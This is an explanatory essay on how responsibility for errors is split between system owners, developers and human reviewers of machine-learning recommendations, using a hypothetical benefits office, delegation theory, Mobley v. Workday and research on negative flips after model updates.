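# Human review of machine-learning recommendations: how responsibility for errors is divided between system owners and end users

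## Who runs a recommending system and who approves its output

Many public bodies, hospitals and companies now make decisions about people in two stages. Software produces a recommendation, then a person approves or overrides it. Some of this software is rule-based, meaning that it applies conditions people wrote, such as "if income exceeds X, refuse". Learned systems instead apply patterns fitted to past data. If a recommendation takes effect only after a person has approved or changed it, the process is called human-in-the-loop review.

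When someone approves a system's recommendation and the decision turns out to be wrong, responsibility may lie with that person or with the organisation that runs the system. How to divide it between them is an old question about office work and machines. A newer claim is that learned systems shift responsibility towards the person who approves the output, in a way that rule-based systems did not. In an early version of this claim from medicine, Challen (2019) reported in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* a general assumption that the clinician would interpret a learned system's recommendation and take responsibility when it was wrong.

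Welfare offices offer some of the clearest examples. Since July 2020 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a tool that matches the health condition a claimant types in to the closest entry on a central list. An agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that the first version matched spellings rather than context and got 35 per cent of cases right, leaving agents to correct the rest. Its replacement gets 87 per cent right. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a machine-learning model the department is testing to choose which claims for another benefit, Universal Credit, staff should re-examine. In the United States, states face federal penalties if they make too many payment errors in the food-stamp programme SNAP. Marketplace's *States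 are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on systems that scan applications for mistakes before benefits are paid.

### The review loop

Stripped down, a reviewed decision runs like this:

1. Data about a case go in: an application form, payslips, an employer's statement.
2. The system computes a recommendation, often with a score attached.
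3. A person reads the recommendation and approves or overrides it.
4. The decision takes effect. The office pays the claim or sends a refusal, and the claimant may appeal.
5. The office stores the outcome and may later use it as training data for the next version of the system.

The fifth step belongs to learned systems. A rule-based system changes only when someone rewrites a rule.

Real offices have more checks than the list shows. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Colorado decides unemployment claims. The worker explains how the job ended, the employer can dispute the account, and an adjudicator questions one or both of them where their accounts differ. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, and quality teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter. The software in the trial was used early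 in this process to draft follow-up questions, which the adjudicators could edit, delete or add to. It did not address eligibility.

It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, reserves the term "human on the loop" for a person who can veto, modify or confirm a decision that the system outputs by default. In human-in-the-loop review, as the term is used here, an unread recommendation has no effect.

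A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, or about forty every working day. A system recommends a decision on each claim, and a caseworker approves or overrides it. In the first version of this example, the system is rule-based, and one rule makes it recommend refusal whenever a claimant's pay in a calendar month exceeds €1,500. Anyone with access to the rules can read this rule and say who wrote it.

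In the second version, a developer has fitted a model to the 50,000 claims that the office decided over the previous five years. For each new claim, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the office's past caseworkers were to refuse a similar claim. People may misread this number as the chance that the claimant is ineligible. The office picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the caseworker's screen shows "refuse" for any claim that scores above it.

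Suppose a claimant works as a cleaner and earns €800 every four weeks, and the law tells the office to average income over the year. Thirteen paydays fall in a year, so one month usually contains two of them, which brings that month's pay to €1,600. The yearly total is €10,400, or about €867 a month, so the cleaner qualifies. The rule-based system still recommends refusal because €1,600 is above the €1,500 limit. The learned system may well do the same if most past files with two payments in one month ended in refusal. In both offices the caseworker approves the recommendation, and the cleaner is wrongly refused. The office with the rule-based system can then fix the error by changing one line, which isn't possible with the learned system.

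### Owner, developer, reviewer and affected person

The system owner, here the benefits office, is the organisation that decides to run the system, sets its thresholds and can change or withdraw it. The developer is whoever built or trained the system. The reviewer, or end user, is the caseworker, and the affected person is the cleaner.

The word "user" causes trouble, because in ordinary speech the cleaner "uses" the benefits service. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal study of software that advises clinicians, is clear on the parallel point: in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* patients are not users of such software, and ought to meet its effects only through the clinician. (Statutes have their own vocabulary; EU law, for instance, calls the developer a "provider".)

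One organisation can fill two of these roles. An office that trains its own model is both owner and developer. Colorado came close to this, since the researchers developed their tool with the state's labour department, trained it on the department's historical claims and kept it inside the department's computing environment. Michigan is further from it. The state runs a "case reader" for food-stamp applications, but Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the reader uses Google's Vertex AI platform. A doctor in a one-person practice who buys a diagnostic tool is both owner and reviewer, so responsibility for an error can be divided only between the doctor and the developer.

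The owner is also more than one person. One person in the office chose the threshold, another set the caseload, and another told the caseworkers how much weight to give the screen. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers, and raises the possibility that caseworkers defer to its output because they believe it is objective, a belief they may have picked up from senior managers. If so, those managers influenced what looks like the reviewer's own choice.

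### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the cleaner's refusal may want to know who caused it, who deserves blame, who should explain it, or who owes the cleaner money. Blame depends on what each person knew and could reasonably have done.

The third of these is accountability. Its standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 paper on the institutions of the European Union, which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional tribunal or, more loosely, a group of clients.

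Under Bovens's definition of accountability, consequences need only be possible, and they need not be formal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody still counts as a forum, because the findings can lead others to act. Accountability also requires more than transparency. The DWP was transparent when it published details of its matching tool in the government's database of algorithms, but it is accountable in Bovens's sense only if a particular forum can question it about the tool and its answers can have consequences.

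Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", which any forum faces in a large organisation. So many people contribute to a policy or decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. He says a forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. He thinks the last option is morally the most adequate for sanctions, because it keeps the penalty in proportion to what the person did. It is also the most laborious, because somebody has to reconstruct the contributions. In the benefits office, the caseworker's contribution is the easiest to reconstruct because their name is on the approval.

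Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that a person can be accountable without being morally responsible. They give the example of strict liability, a legal duty to pay that does not depend on fault. Someone can also be at fault and have nobody in particular to answer to.

In the cleaner's claim, all four can fall to different parties. Suppose an engineer at an outside contractor prepared the training data and recorded pay by calendar month. That choice caused the bad recommendation, but the caseworker's approval was also a cause, since no refusal would have gone out without it. Nobody had told the engineer about four-weekly pay, so blaming the engineer seems harsh. A department head at the office, who had read two complaints about this exact problem and left the system running, seems to be the person to blame. The ombudsman summons the director,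 who must explain the complaints despite never having heard of them. The office pays the arrears from its budget.

If the payslips, with their four-week intervals, had been open on the caseworker's screen and the caseworker had approved the refusal in ten seconds, the caseworker would also deserve some of the blame. The director would still have to appear before the ombudsman, and the office would still owe the arrears. Arguments about "responsibility" for reviewed decisions often go wrong because one side is talking about fault and the other about who pays.

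Lawsuits over a faulty system that flagged fraud in unemployment claims left the state of Michigan with $75 million of liability, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of AI in public benefits.

### Reviewing decisions and labelling data

"Human in the loop" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to people who help train a model. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe the typical case: the model selects examples where its predictions are uncertain, and people supply the correct labels, but the model still makes the decision. Natarajan and colleagues prefer the term "AI-in-the-loop" when a person makes the decision and the software assists, so under their usage a caseworker with real authority over claims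 is not a human in the loop.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion about the human's role to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm. In debates over autonomous weapons, the human must authorise a grave action, and in machine learning, the human's responses become training material.

A labeller who marks an old file wrongly makes a future model slightly worse, while a reviewer, such as a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal, leaves the cleaner without money this month. But in the version of the benefits office that uses a learned model, the caseworker can do both jobs with one click, because the approval settles the claim and may also be used to train the next model. The caseworker may not know about the second effect.

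### Why put a person in the loop at all?

The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition is narrow on purpose: it leaves out the people who design the system or choose its training data, because lawmakers tend to look only at the individual involved in the particular decision. Within that limit it covers people who oversee a system as well as people who must approve its output, and it includes the rubber-stamper, because the law regularly puts people into these positions without making sure that they can do the job. They complain that policymakers seldom say what the job is, and they collect nine possible answers. Applied to the benefits office, these are:

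| Role | What the caseworker is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, adapt a sound general recommendation to an unusual case, counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the claimant can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Show the claimant the respect of a decision by a fellow human being |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility for the decision |
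| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who deal with it |

One caseworker can fill several of these roles at once, and some of the roles conflict. A person whose role is to slow decisions down will disappoint a manager who bought the system to save time.

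Most people think of human review as having a corrective role, and Michigan's fraud system, MIDAS, shows why. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not reply and began to seize wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, and a process that still produces so many wrong findings after review is very bad.

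Of the roles a human reviewer can fill, accountability is the suspect one. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately answer for it. But an organisation can also assign responsibility to somebody who has none of these, so that the reviewer takes the blame instead of the organisation or the developer. They call this reviewer a "liability sponge", M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who bears the lawsuits and professional sanctions after something goes wrong, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

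The two kinds of reviewer look alike from outside. The public register entry for Avola states that the tool decides nothing and that a caseworker has the final say, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* calls a "comforting but shaky" assurance. The DWP gives a similar assurance about its Universal Credit trial. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that much American policy on public-sector AI now relies on the same safeguard, and warns that policymakers may mistake human presence for human judgement. A job description that gives a benefits caseworker the "final say" does not show whether the caseworker can see the payslips, knows that the system mishandles four-weekly pay, or has more than a few minutes for each claim.

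## Delegation: which tasks are handed over and which duties stay behind

The director of a benefits office cannot personally decide 10,000 claims a year, so the office hires caseworkers and gives them the power to approve or refuse claims. The director still has to answer for the results. Delegation generally transfers a task to someone else along with some rights and duties, while other duties stay with the person who delegated it. When the office adds software that recommends decisions, part of the caseworker's task moves to the software, which an ombudsman cannot summon.

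### Principals and agents

Principal-agent theory is economists' standard account of how delegation goes wrong. A principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and lets the agent make some of the decisions. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may want different things. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems that follow. Before the agreement, the principal cannot tell whether the agent has the skills the task needs ("hidden information"). Afterwards, the agent may pursue other interests without the principal seeing it ("hidden action").

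The office wants correct decisions. A caseworker with a long list also wants to finish it, and an approval after ten seconds may look the same in the file as one after ten minutes. The usual remedies are to vet people before hiring them, monitor their work and reward good results. But rewards can backfire if, for example, the office pays a bonus for every closed claim, which widens the gap between its aims and the caseworker's.

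The office is also a principal in relation to the software, but here the theory fits less neatly. Hidden information is a serious problem, since nobody at the office may know how the model treats four-weekly pay until they test it. Hidden action is harder to apply, because the model has no career or salary to protect. But somebody chose to have it predict past caseworkers' refusals rather than eligibility, and the two differ wherever those caseworkers kept making the same mistake. Testing might fix that, but a bonus won't. If an outside company built the model, hidden action returns in its ordinary form, because the company may know about a weakness and have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

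### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Different people often hold the two. For example, a minister signs a letter that a civil servant drafted from a file only the civil servant has read. The minister has the right to refuse, but in practice the civil servant has decided what the letter says.

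Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI advice for managers. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also cites the economist Wouter Dessein's condition that delegating to a better-informed agent is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In the benefits office's software, the closest thing to a preference is the target the developer chose, which is another reason to worry about a model that predicts refusals instead of eligibility.

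Suppose one caseworker handles all forty of the office's daily claims in eight hours, or twelve minutes per claim. The screen shows a score and the word "refuse". The payslips are in another database, and finding and reading them takes fifteen minutes per claim. The caseworker has full formal authority, and no manager will block an override. But reading every file would take ten hours, so the caseworker follows the recommendation on most claims without opening the file. The caseworker has both formal and real authority only over the few claims whose files they read.

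A caseworker's real authority can vary from one claim to the next. The override rate doesn't show whether they have it, because a caseworker who reads every file and overrides 2 per cent of recommendations has real authority, while one who overrides 2 per cent at random does not. Authority that the caseworker lacks rests with other people rather than with the software. Someone at the office set the threshold for recommending refusal at 0.7, and by lowering it to 0.6, that person could increase the number of recommended refusals without consulting any caseworker.

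### Software that takes on tasks and hands them out

Economists developed these theories for relations between people. In 2021 Baird and Maruping, who study information systems, argued that software can take part in delegation too. Researchers in their field had mostly asked how people use software to reach their goals, which makes the software a passive tool, like a hammer. Baird and Maruping thought this picture no longer fitted systems that can initiate action, take on tasks with ambiguous requirements and seek the best result under uncertainty. They called these systems "agentic". The learned system in the benefits office is a modest example: it scores each claim as it arrives, and nobody has written down what it should look for. (The rule-based system also starts unprompted, but its author has settled in advance what it will recommend at any level of pay.)

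*Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Svensson and Keller, describes delegation as a transfer in which a delegator hands over rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcome, and a proxy accepts them. A person or a system can fill either role. The paper lists the mechanisms of the transfer as appraisal, distribution and coordination. The cleaner's claim shows how each works.

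In appraisal, the delegator compares the other party's abilities with its own. This judgement may be reasoned or emotional, and it can change with experience. For example, the office might run the model on last year's claims, find that it agrees with the caseworkers nine times out of ten, and decide that this is good enough. This test cannot reveal the problem with four-weekly pay, because the caseworkers made the same mistake as the model.

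Distribution is the handover, which can be a plain transfer or the result of a negotiation. Rules can limit what the proxy may do. Here the system receives the right to read the cleaner's pay records and the task of scoring the claim. The office gives the right to refuse the claim to the caseworker, not the system, and sets a rule that no refusal goes out without approval.

Coordination follows the handover and means monitoring the work and updating the rules. It takes time and attention, which the office may have bought the system to save. It also depends on accountability, predictability and common understanding, and the last of these is missing in the cleaner's case. The caseworker knows that the law averages income over the year and wrongly assumes that the score reflects this.

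The framework also covers the task and its outcome. An office can split some tasks into pieces and delegate them separately. In a claim, for example, adding up pay is one piece and deciding whether two flatmates are really a couple is another. Outcomes then affect later appraisals. If the cleaner appeals and wins, the office has a reason to trust the system less with four-weekly pay, but if the cleaner gives up, the office may well record the refusal as a success.

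A system can also delegate tasks to a person. Guggenberger and colleagues give the example of breast-cancer screening with software from the company Vara. The software decides the scans it can assess with high certainty and refers the rest to a radiologist. In the study they cite, this arrangement caught a larger share of cancers, and cleared a larger share of healthy patients, than the software or a radiologist working alone. They also cite research by Fügener and others in which people were bad at choosing what to delegate, and worse at it than the software, because they misjudged their own abilities.

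If the benefits office copies this, the system pays claims that score below 0.2, refuses those above 0.8, and sends the rest to the caseworker. Claims at either end no longer get human-in-the-loop review. Appraisal now means that the system must estimate whether the caseworker would do better on a given claim. Guggenberger and colleagues, who interviewed thirteen experts, conclude that a system's confidence in its own output is often not enough, and that it would also need to take account of the person's strengths, workload and availability. Distribution gives the caseworker both the claim and the decision on it. In coordination, the caseworker may have to supply information the system lacks, such as the payslips.

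If the model has learned the office's old mistake, it might give the cleaner's claim a score of 0.9, and the system would then refuse the claim without a caseworker seeing it. Referral by confidence sends caseworkers only the cases where the model's confidence is low, so it misses errors like this one, where the confidence is high. No reviewer shares responsibility for the error, and the obvious person to ask about it is whoever set the threshold at 0.8.

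It is less clear how often software itself delegates tasks to people. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. Delegation went from student to chatbot: in all the recurring appraisals, students assessed the chatbot, and they transferred rights and responsibilities to it. The students also did nearly all the coordinating, though the chatbot occasionally asked for more information. Most people would recognise this kind of use, but the assignments were low-stakes, the chatbots were early ones, and nobody had set the software up to refer cases.

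### Ideal delegation and how it fails

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) sets demanding conditions for a person who delegates tasks to a machine to keep full moral and causal responsibility for its actions as well as their own. Every delegated task must contribute to the person's goal in the way they intended. The person must control the machine indirectly, with a reasonable guarantee that it merely carries out their will. They must also know that relying on the machine can change their beliefs, and possibly their values.

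Delegation in practice rarely meets this standard. In Loi and Spielkamp's main example, a human resources employee uses software that scans CVs and rates applicants. Because she was poorly trained, she doesn't know that she is using it for posts it doesn't suit. Management strongly encourages her to use it, and she has little time. With different training, incentives or deadlines, she would spend longer evaluating the candidates herself.

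One problem here is that responsibility is distributed. Management is partly responsible for the recruiter's reliance on the ratings. This is another case of Bovens's problem of many hands, except that software also contributed to the outcome.

Loi and Spielkamp call another failure externally induced acceptance. It occurs when someone else imposes goals that conflict with the user's own, and the user would lose too much by avoiding the system. In their example, a woman joins a social network because all her friends are on it. The company designed the network to maximise her screen time, so she sees her friends in person less than she would like, but leaving would be worse. An employer that orders staff to use a system creates both this problem and distributed responsibility.

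The remaining failure is acceptance through ignorance, where a person relies on a system without understanding it well enough to control it. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a man with hopeless ideas about his ideal partner who signs up to an experiment on a dating app without grasping what it involves. The app deliberately gives him the worst match according to its own algorithm, and the match turns out to be a great success. He still had no control over the process, because he would have turned the partner down if he had known how the app chose her. Loi and Spielkamp also include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, in this category.

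The recruiter suffers from all of these, which becomes clear when a rejected candidate asks for reasons. She can truthfully reply that she had to rank the applicants, that the ratings looked fair and accurate, and that she could do no better in the time she had. Loi and Spielkamp think no reasonable questioner should be satisfied with this, because the software was unsuitable for the post and she cannot explain its ranking. They add that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability either. She is in this position because her boss decided how much time and training she got and the developer decided what the software would score highly, but they may owe the candidate no answer.

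Loi and Spielkamp say that many arrangements without computers raise the same difficulties. A badly trained clerk with a paper scoring sheet could face them, and so could a hurried caseworker whose manager imposes a rule-based system. This counts against a strong version of the claim that learned systems moved responsibility towards the reviewer. The main difference with a learned system is that the caseworker knows less about how it reaches its recommendations, because the model cannot simply be read as the €1,500 rule could.

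### Who is really delegating?

Baird and Maruping describe systems as accepting responsibility, but the word has two meanings here. A system can be responsible for checking income as a thermostat is responsible for the temperature of a room. It cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense, because it has no conduct to justify and no penalty or loss of reputation to fear. Svensson and Keller accept that the person usually remains ultimately responsible even after handing over the task. A defender of Baird and Maruping's framework could reply that it explains how people and software divide work, which requires only the first sense of "responsible". That is reasonable, but it does not follow from "the system was responsible for the income check" that no person was.

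The framework also leaves out the system's programmer and owner. Its basic unit is one person and one system, and Guggenberger and colleagues, following Baird and Maruping, count only the person who works with the system as the human, not the programmer who built it. But when software refers a claim to a caseworker, it applies a threshold that somebody in the office chose, so it seems more accurate to say that the office delegates to the caseworker through the software. Otherwise a study of delegation could trace every step of the cleaner's claim without mentioning the organisation that runs the system.

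An owner may in turn depend on a developer. Park calls it "stacked delegation" when an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. Park is writing about commercial language models, which vendors train towards goals such as safety and honesty before selling access. A customer can write instructions for the model but cannot undo that training.

Park puts a number on how hard it is to reverse a recommendation. Suppose that, under neutral instructions, a model recommends option B with probability *p*, and the organisation has good reason to want option A. To bring the model even to the point of indifference, the instructions must shift its answers by at least

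½ ln(½ / *p*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *p*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0.51 when *p* is 90 per cent, 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. In Park's model, the vendor's training limits how much shift is possible, and instructions can produce shift up to that limit but cannot raise it. Park's experiments with twenty decision scenarios are consistent with this: a version of Meta's Llama model with this training was much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure than one without it.

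Park rightly concludes that managers stay responsible for decisions whose limits they did not set. But the system's owner still has some control. The organisation chose the vendor, and it can stop using the model or tell its staff to disregard the advice on certain questions. The office with its own scoring model has more control, since it can change the threshold immediately.

When an employer imposes a system, it is doubtful that the reviewer delegates anything to it. A caseworker in this position did not appraise the software, agree to its terms or have any way to decline it. It is better to say that the office delegated twice, giving the assessment to the software and the approval to the caseworker. A person who picks an assistant can fairly be held responsible for that choice, but the caseworker did not choose the software.

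Caseworkers may still do some of the delegating themselves. A caseworker who has the payslips open on the screen and ten minutes to spare, but doesn't read them, has handed the check over to the software. So the caseworker's duty to check seems to extend about as far as their ability to do so, which fits the common view that accountability should follow control.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit concerns the delegation of hiring tasks to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and says all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In this case, the employers are the system owners, their recruiters are the reviewers, and Workday is the developer.

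Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley therefore argued that Workday was an agent because the companies had delegated part of their hiring to it. Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that these laws did not cover it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the agency argument to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

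Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their traditional functions to a third party, which may be liable too. Deciding who gets an interview is such a function, whether the third party uses clerks or software. Lin compared the case to an older one about a company that administered retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. By Workday's logic, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

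Most software vendors are still safe from liability. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the email provider that carries the rejections has taken part in the decision. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way."

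Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

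The order decided only that Mobley's allegation was plausible, and at that stage a court takes the facts in a complaint as true. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose or was an employment agency. The timing of the rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. An email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, but an employer's own filter, such as a required licence, could also have produced it. In that case the software would only have been applying the employer's criteria.

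Lin's test distinguishes rote software from software that takes part in decisions. This resembles the distinction between rule-based and learned systems, but the test concerns the function delegated, so a vendor that wrote its own fixed rules for rejecting people might well fail it. Where the test shifts liability, it does so towards the developer, without releasing the employer. This differs sharply from the assumption Challen reported in medicine, that the person who reads the recommendation will be held responsible for it.

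Agency law requires an agent to act subject to the principal's control, which is awkward here because employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, let alone direct them. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right of control is enough even if the employer never uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and override individual recommendations. This is weak control compared with understanding what the system does. Lin had treated the lack of tight control as a reason to let the claim against Workday proceed, since holding only the employers liable might not be enough to correct it.

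Chang also considers software that only recommends, leaving the decision to a recruiter. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation, because it then carries the weight of a rejection, but not if they treat it as one input among several. This is close to a legal test based on Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority, though no court has adopted it in these terms. Oddly, Workday's liability would then depend on how carefully other companies' employees read applications, and the same product could make it an agent at one firm and only a supplier at another. California's regulations of October 2025 look simpler to apply. They define an agent as anyone who exercises, on the employer's behalf, a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system, and the definition doesn't mention overrides.

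Workday's defence rests on the recruiters' formal authority. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age-discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their other claims as a class. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that Workday used the same screening design across its customers, so a court could settle the matter once for everyone.

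On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the class and to break up the age group. According to Boursorama's wire report *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday's central argument is that the applicants have not shown that the company made hiring decisions for its customers. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) adds that Workday thinks a court could judge agency only job by job, because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Workday also points out that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little without rejection rates, since most applicants for most jobs hear nothing back. The job-by-job argument is stronger because, if agency depends on real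 authority, whether Workday acts as an agent may well depend on whether a recruiter reads every application or only the top ten.

Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was anybody's agent.

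## Why errors of learned systems are harder to foresee and to correct as a group

Mobley v. Workday turns on who made the decisions. Responsibility can also depend on who is able to find mistakes and put them right, and here there is an argument that learned systems leave the reviewer with more to answer for than rule-based systems did:

1. People can find a rule's faults by reading the rule or testing it.
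2. One faulty rule defines the set of cases it spoiled, so the owner can correct them together.
3. A learned system's errors have no common cause that anyone can read off in the same way.
4. Retraining the system to remove some of its errors creates others.
5. So somebody has to catch the errors case by case, and that person is the reviewer.

Challen contrasts learned systems in medicine with traditional decision-support systems, in which each rule has a known origin, ideally in published evidence. A learned system is less accurate for patients whom its training data represent poorly, perhaps because they are at a different stage of the disease or had their scan on a different machine. A doctor who doesn't know how the developer trained the system can't easily tell whether a given patient is one of them.

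### The argument in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the legal income limit for the benefit rises from €1,500 to €1,550 a month on January 1, and nobody at the office updates the rule. Over the year, 180 of the 10,000 claimants earn more than the old limit but no more than the new one. They qualify in every other respect, but the office refuses them all. When someone notices, one database query for refused claims with pay between the two limits returns exactly those 180. The office can fix the rule by changing one number, then rerun the claims and pay the arrears without the caseworkers who approved the refusals having to reopen any files.

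In the office with the learned system, the model recommends the wrong decision on 400 of the 10,000 claims. Some of these claimants are paid every four weeks, some are self-employed, and many have nothing obvious in common. The developer adds corrected files to the training data and retrains the model. The new version gets 150 of the 400 right but gets 60 claims wrong that the old version got right, which leaves 310 errors.

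| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,540 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 150 | 250 |

The new model is better on average, but sixty people who would have received a correct recommendation now get a wrong one. Nobody at the office chose these people or knows who they are.

### Negative flips

Researchers call these sixty cases negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, showed that they occur even when the task and data stay the same. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both copies classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of them. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2 per cent of the images, with no gain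 in accuracy. Training reduces the average number of errors but does not determine which images are misclassified.

Papers divide the number of flips by different totals, so their figures are easy to misread. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, which gives 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6 per cent, in the benefits office. Other researchers divide by the cases that the old model got right, which makes little difference here but doubles the rate for a model that is right only half the time. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing by the new model's errors instead. That gives 60 out of 310, so the update caused 19 per cent of the new model's errors.

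The share of previously correct answers that a language model gets wrong after an update varies widely. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models on six tests and found shares between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent. The highest figure comes from an update of the Mistral model on competition mathematics, where overall accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. On a broad multiple-choice exam, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 8.2 points higher than its predecessor but got 274 of the 999 questions wrong that the predecessor had answered correctly. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because a model that guesses will get some questions right and then get them wrong on the next attempt.

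Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested a task closer to office work. They gave successive versions of a model the same instructions for grading a document's relevance to a search, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. From Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3 per cent of grades went from right to wrong, compared with 28.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they fit the paper's accuracy results only as shares of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the items that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The test is strict, since a grade that misses by one point on a four-point scale counts as wrong.

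A benefits office is more likely to retrain its own model on another year of claims than to swap one commercial model for another. That causes flips too. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious method, training a new model on the old and new data together, leads to a high rate of negative flips. (If the new data include caseworkers' wrong approvals, the office has a further problem.)

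Research offers only partial guidance on predicting which claims will flip. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that when models were repeatedly retrained on simulated data, predictions changed most for individuals whose true risk was neither high nor low. A larger training set reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. For the office, this suggests watching claims that score near the 0.7 threshold. But *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that flips can also affect cases that the old model got right with high confidence, for instance because of a misleading pattern in the data. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's, and found none that worked best for every task and every update.

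So the premise that retraining creates new errors has good support. The premises about rules are weaker than they look.

### Faults in rules also go unnoticed

A single rule is easy to read, but large rule-based systems contain thousands. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts should fit together. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen assessed its upkeep that year and reported that about half the rules changed every year. Which rule applied next depended on what earlier rules had done to the order, so an engineer could understand every rule and still fail to predict the effect of changing one. Digital eventually had to develop a new method for organising the rules.

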